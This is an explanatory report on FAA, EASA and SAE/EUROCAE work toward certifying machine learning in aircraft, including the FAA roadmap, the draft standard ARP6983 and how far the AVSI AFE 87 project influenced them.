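| Draft policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early | End of 2024 | Apparently not published |
| Draft policy memo listing points for applicants and the FAA to discuss | End of 2024 | Apparently not published |
| Training in AI safety assurance for FAA staff and designees | Third quarter of 2025 | Unclear |
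| Position papers on particular uses | First quarter of 2026 | Unclear; no draft open for comment in September |
| Advisory circulars | None given | No draft open for comment in September |

The entries for September are based on the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, which listed no documents on September 28, 2026. The FAA may have written the first two drafts on time and kept them internal, since it promised only drafts in the roadmap. Internal drafts would not help companies much, because companies were meant to learn from the policy statement when to approach the agency and to use the memo as a starting point for an issue paper.

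The meetings with industry have continued. At one in August 2025, NASA gave a talk on tools for verifying AI (Agogino, 2025, *AI Verification Tools*). In June 2026, the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of their work on certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

The FAA promised to update the roadmap periodically, but Version I still appears to be the only one. It is out of date in at least one respect, because it cites Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation probably has little practical effect, since the FAA used the order as background and based its plan on its own authority over aviation safety. Pham was still presenting the roadmap's principles to an international workshop four months after the revocation.

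Separately from approving AI on board aircraft, the FAA is considering AI for its own work. In November 2026, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that the agency was exploring AI as an aid to certifying novel aircraft, as reported by Daleo (2026) in *Bedford*. The roadmap had already described this as a longer-term possibility, with AI reviewing an applicant's compliance documents for gaps.

### What the research has produced

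FAA research on neural networks began before the roadmap. In 2022 the agency published a report on Daedalean's camera-based landing system, designed as a backup to GPS and other navigation aids in small aircraft. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system identified both runways from its training data and new ones during flight tests. A main purpose of the research was to assess Daedalean's development process to inform later FAA policy.

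*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a broader report published in June 2026, covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. The researchers evaluated existing verification methods, frameworks for implementing AI, and ways to reduce risk in flight, including runtime assurance and plans for handling failures. According to the abstract, they concluded that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification. They recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

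AVSI had reached much the same conclusion in 2020. The research ended just after the roadmap came out, so the report describes the problem the roadmap was meant to address and contains little about whether the plan is working.

The roadmap also scheduled its own research. A comparison of training methods was due at the end of 2024. A catalog of unexpected behavior in trained models and an assessment of black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, were due a year later. An assessment of numerical methods for analyzing models was due by mid-2026. The June 2026 report does not clearly correspond to any of these projects.

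### Did the FAA take its ideas from AVSI?

We have good reason to suspect a connection between AVSI's work and the FAA's roadmap. FAA staff were members of AFE 87, and both AVSI and the FAA concluded that existing guidance was not enough for a trained network. Both put fixed models first and discuss the Overarching Properties and runtime assurance. The roadmap doesn't list its drafters, so they could have included people from AFE 87.

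Bezzecchi and colleagues make the most direct claim of a link. They write that the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns raised in AFE 87, but they cite no FAA document for this. One of the three works for Collins and another for a subsidiary of Airbus, both AVSI members. Even if the FAA did endorse AVSI's concerns, it may not have adopted AVSI's proposed solutions.

The FAA's roadmap does not mention AVSI. In it, the FAA attributes the principles to the meetings with industry and to experience in aviation. In September 2024 Pham said that EASA's pioneering work had also helped inform the roadmap, and showed a timeline that included EASA's publications and the SAE and EUROCAE draft but not AFE 87. Pham, who joined the FAA two years after AVSI published its report, told Adams that EASA was "very instrumental" in explaining the problem at the beginning.

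The shared ideas are also weak evidence that the roadmap draws on AVSI. The Overarching Properties came out of FAA-sponsored work before AFE 87, and the roadmap cites a NASA paper on them. EASA also restricts its first approvals to fixed models, whose training ends before use. Almost anyone starting from the existing certification system would make the same choice, because that system approves a finished design.

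AVSI made runtime assurance one of its main proposals, while the FAA lists it as a research topic and asks why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. The usual answer is that the backup is safe but performs worse, for example by turning away from obstacles much earlier than necessary. The FAA also suggests extensive stress testing to deal with failures that engineers cannot identify in advance, whereas AVSI cited Butler and Finelli's argument against relying on testing alone. An FAA team working closely from AVSI's report would probably have responded to that argument.

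Even so, AVSI probably had some influence through people and companies. The FAA members of AFE 87 presumably took what they learned back to the agency, and AVSI's members could attend the FAA's meetings through SAE and the trade associations. An engineer from Collins chaired AFE 87, and the company's cruise altitude function resembles the kind of test case AVSI wanted for its follow-on project. However, no public document traces the function to AVSI, and Collins had its own commercial reasons to build it.

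## What does the draft standard ARP6983 ask for, and what did AVSI contribute to it?

Under the draft of ARP6983, a manufacturer would develop a machine learning model through a dedicated, documented process and then build it into the aircraft under the existing software and hardware standards. Two people who worked on AFE 87 hold posts in the committee writing the draft, so AVSI's part in it is better documented than its part in the FAA's roadmap. There is much less evidence that the draft's content came from AVSI.

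### Seven years of drafting

SAE International and EUROCAE set up the joint committee in June 2019, a year before AVSI released its study. SAE calls the committee G-34 and EUROCAE calls it WG-114. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its members want regulators to recognize the standard as a means of compliance.

They began by working out where the existing standards fall short. Their first report, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE numbers ER-022, reviews the standards for systems, software and hardware and outlines what a new one would need. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's web page, allows six months for the report, but it took 22. The committee calls it the Statement of Concerns. Most of the concerns that Bezzecchi and colleagues list from it are familiar from AFE 87, such as gaps in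 training data and behavior that conventional tests may not reveal. Another is that a model's uncertain outputs feed into conventional systems whose designers expect predictable inputs.

EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2025) adds that the exercise helped the SAE and EUROCAE groups reach a common understanding of the techniques. The committee has published only one other document so far, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), also known as ER-027. It classifies the techniques in 25 pages and contains no guidance or safety objectives.

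The standard itself has taken longer. The committee was on draft 5B in December 2023, when it held its 24th full meeting, hosted by Embraer in Brazil. SAE Update (2024) reports about 40 members in the room and more than 100 online. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation the committee gave to the FAA, describes Draft 7 and reports that an SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment on August 1, 2025, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives mid-September as the deadline.

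ARP6983 was still a draft in late October 2026, when EUROCAE's web page gave December 31, 2026 as the target for publication. Before July 2025, the page gave the end of 2025, and EUROCAE and SAE then moved the target to June 2026 and later to the third quarter. The new date probably just means "by the end of the year", because the page also gives December 31 as the publication date of both earlier reports, which came out on April 30, 2021 and December 12, 2024.

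EUROCAE held the consultation under the title "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI", but now lists the document as "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". The new title is more accurate, since the draft covers only some machine learning and no other kinds of AI.

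### Two V's make a W

Engineers often draw development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs up through testing to the finished system. The draft joins two V's into a W. In the first V, engineers produce a trained model and verify it. In the second, they turn that model into software or hardware and integrate it with the rest of the system.

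Under the draft standard, engineers treat a machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, as a single entity for assurance. A constituent may contain several items, such as a program that prepares camera images and a chip that runs the network. It may also be a small part of one item, such as the Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude and is one part of a larger program.

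The work on a constituent, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers derive the constituent's requirements from those of the system and lay out its logical architecture.
2. They set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They build, train and optimize the model.
4. They validate the requirements and architecture, which means checking that these are correct, complete and suitable for the purpose.
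5. They verify the results, which means checking that the datasets, the data processing and the trained model meet their requirements.
6. They map the model onto the real system or software architecture and make sure that its performance will survive the move.
7. Programmers and hardware engineers implement it under DO-178C and DO-254, and the team checks the model again once it is part of the whole.

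(The "validation" set in step 2 has little to do with the validation in step 4.)

The standards for aircraft systems and safety assessment still apply above the constituent, and those for software and hardware items still apply below it. The committee has in effect added a layer between them. Aviation already has a similar layer in DO-297, which covers integrated modular avionics, where many functions share the same computers.

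*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies an interim version of the draft to a system that finds objects in images. The developers start from the operational design domain of the whole system and derive one for the constituent, which determines what the input dataset has to cover. They design a model to meet the constituent's requirements, refine it into one or more "ML model item descriptions", and implement these on the target hardware. The item description is the handover between the two V's because it specifies what a programmer has to build without referring to training.

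An example with invented numbers for a similar detector shows why the handover needs its own check. Suppose an aircraft searches for boats, and the constituent must find at least 95% of those within five kilometers, in clear air or haze. On a test set of 10,000 such boats, the trained model finds 9,600, or 96%, and passes. But the aircraft's processor stores each weight as an 8-bit number, which can take only 256 values, so most weights shift slightly. The deployed model finds 9,450 boats, or 94.5%, and fails.

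Testing each item separately might not reveal this, because the program that prepares the images and the chip that runs the network can each match their descriptions while small deviations in both add up and make the system miss a boat. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore stress that engineers have to compare the implemented model with the trained one in the context of the whole system or program.

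The second V also creates work for people who don't train models. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes an accelerator, a hardware design specialized for the arithmetic in neural networks. A compiler translates the model into instructions for the accelerator. To use it in avionics, the developers would have to verify that the translation preserves the model's meaning. They treat compliance with DO-178C and DO-254 as a key consideration in developing the compiler because the draft relies heavily on those two standards.

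### Why the first issue stops at level C

The first issue covers aircraft with and without a crew, and ground systems for managing air traffic. It applies only to models that engineers train offline on labeled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C or the equivalent levels for ground systems. A manufacturer has to assess the hazards first, and can't use the standard if the assessment leads to level A or B.

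Members could not agree on initial guidance for those two levels. The committee decides by consensus, with regulators taking part, so a serious objection is enough to keep something out. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report who argued for what, but they write that EASA applies the same limit to its own first approvals because there is little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted assurance technique for the most critical uses. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly describe the limit as a guard against the uncertainty of a new technology.

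The existing software standard, DO-178C, probably makes agreement harder. It adds stricter coverage measures at levels B and A, but these reveal little about a neural network, so the committee would need to find equally demanding replacements. The committee's ceiling applies to individual items, so a manufacturer might still put a level C network behind a trusted monitor in a more critical system, if the safety assessment supports that.

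The first issue also excludes human factors and information security. Each now has a subgroup, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on each. The second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A report on how far the current draft would fit reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

### The FAA's objection

The FAA takes part in the committee but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed model, where the FAA's own six characteristics apply.

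This is partly a matter of emphasis, since the draft also requires engineers to test the model against its requirements. But the concern is reasonable, because a good process is evidence of a good product only if people have seen the process work. Industry has used DO-178C and its predecessors for decades, but nobody has comparable experience with a process for training networks.

The committee defended its approach at an FAA meeting in August 2025, where the agency's Trung Pham had invited it to speak. SAE International and EUROCAE argued that the draft limits risk by excluding online learning and the most critical functions. Requirements come from the system level, and the possible effect on safety determines which objectives a developer must meet. The committee also called its approach performance-based, arguing that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds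 and error acceptance".

The limits on use reduce the harm that a bad model could do but do not help anyone recognize one. The claim about performance comes closer to the FAA's position, but it is too strong, because a performance threshold makes a system safe only if somebody has chosen the measure with the hazards in mind. The invented boat detector missed 400 boats out of 10,000 before deployment. If 300 of the boats were in haze, it could have missed all 300 and still scored 96%.

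People close to the committee are aware of this. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) is about the link between the two and thanks committee members for many fruitful discussions of it. According to RTCA's account of an industry workshop, Kim Wasson of Joby Aviation distinguished process assurance from performance assurance and said the second needs refined requirements, robust validation and an explicit rationale. Wasson also proposed a group to work on performance before anyone tries to standardize it, which suggests the FAA's alternative isn't ready either.

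The most practical response so far is a joint initiative on use cases by the committee and the FAA. Its participants presented the initiative at another FAA meeting in November 2024. A worked example lets both sides examine the same evidence and ask what the process records add to tests of the finished model. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish its report on use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives the date as June 2027.

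EUROCAE has meanwhile dropped the words "process standard" from the title. That may be a concession to the FAA, or just a tidier name.

### EASA's timetable

EASA has less reason to object to the method, because its own guidance already contains much of it, including counterparts to the W-shaped process, the machine learning constituent and learning assurance. Learning assurance is the draft's term for the work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA's main concern was that the standard would arrive too late for RMT.0742, the rulemaking task under which it is preparing the rules on AI in aviation that the EU's AI Act requires.

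It also set conditions for recognizing the standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The committee must keep both aircraft and air traffic systems in scope and cover constituents and models from end to end. The content must also reflect a wide range of industry practice, based on several use cases and on experience from research and current certification projects. Draft 7 appears to satisfy the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge while the report on use cases is unfinished.

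EASA's first formal proposal under RMT.0742 refers to the draft standard, and EUROCAE gives March 2026 as the end of the consultation on that proposal. The reference is a good sign for eventual recognition in Europe, but if the committee changes an important objective before publication, EASA will have to check that its proposal still fits.

The bigger risk for manufacturers is that only one regulator accepts ARP6983. DO-178C is useful largely because both the FAA and EASA recognize it, so a company can prepare one set of evidence for both. If EASA recognizes ARP6983 and the FAA keeps its reservations, a company might have to follow it for Europe and produce different evidence for the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to certify.

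### What came from AVSI

AVSI's clearest contribution is the people from its project who work on the standard. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) says that members of the project's management committee had actively promoted the creation of the SAE and EUROCAE committees and intended to contribute to them. At least two people from the project did contribute. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, one of the project's six members from Collins Aerospace, became secretary of WG-114 and still holds the post, now for Simmonds Precision Products. David Redman of AVSI, who co-wrote the report, is the group's document editor.

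An editor can influence a standard's wording, but this committee has more than a hundred active members, a formal ballot and 1,800 comments to answer, so it does not simply adopt its editor's views. Both chairs also come from AVSI member companies, Airbus and Thales, but companies of that size would be on the committee with or without AVSI.

Leading members of the committee also studied AFE 87. Fateh Kaakai, one of the committee's two chairs, wrote *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (2022) with Dmitriev and other colleagues. The paper compared the learning assurance objectives that the committee was drafting with seven outside documents, including AFE 87, EASA's guidance and the white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues. Only three of the seven covered more than half of the objectives. The comparison checked AFE 87 against the committee's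 list, but it does not show that any objective on the list came from AVSI.

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that AFE 87 documented the concerns first and AIR6988 later documented the same ones. But the two groups worked on the problem at the same time for about a year, so ideas could have passed in either direction. SAE's public description of AIR6988 mentions no outside sources, so it doesn't show whether the document cites AFE 87. Bezzecchi and colleagues also list work that the committee considered in developing its basic concepts: the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, a University of York method for assuring autonomous systems, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The list does not include AFE 87. It may be incomplete, but one of its three authors works for Collins, whose engineer chaired the AVSI project, and would presumably have known of a strong connection.

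Another test is to compare the draft with the four standards that AVSI asked for in 2020.

| AVSI's request | What the draft offers |
|---|---|
| Curating training data | A data management process, with quality criteria and separate datasets |
| Training models | A model design process that covers building, training and optimization |
| Making the safety case | Objectives for the constituent; safety assessment of the system stays under existing standards |
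| Using simulation and modeling for assurance | No separate process among those that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe |

The draft matches the first two requests well, but any standard for machine learning would probably cover data and training. The committee mostly did not adopt AVSI's more distinctive proposals. AVSI wanted a standard for demonstrating a safety case and was interested in the open-ended arguments of the Overarching Properties, but the committee wrote a list of objectives to meet, much as DO-178C does. Runtime assurance, another of AVSI's main proposals, is also not among the draft's core processes.

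AVSI might have had more effect on the content of the draft standard through AFE 89, the follow-on project that probably never ran. AVSI planned for the project's participants to liaise with other organizations in the field, and the project's test case would have been the kind of worked example the committee is still short of.
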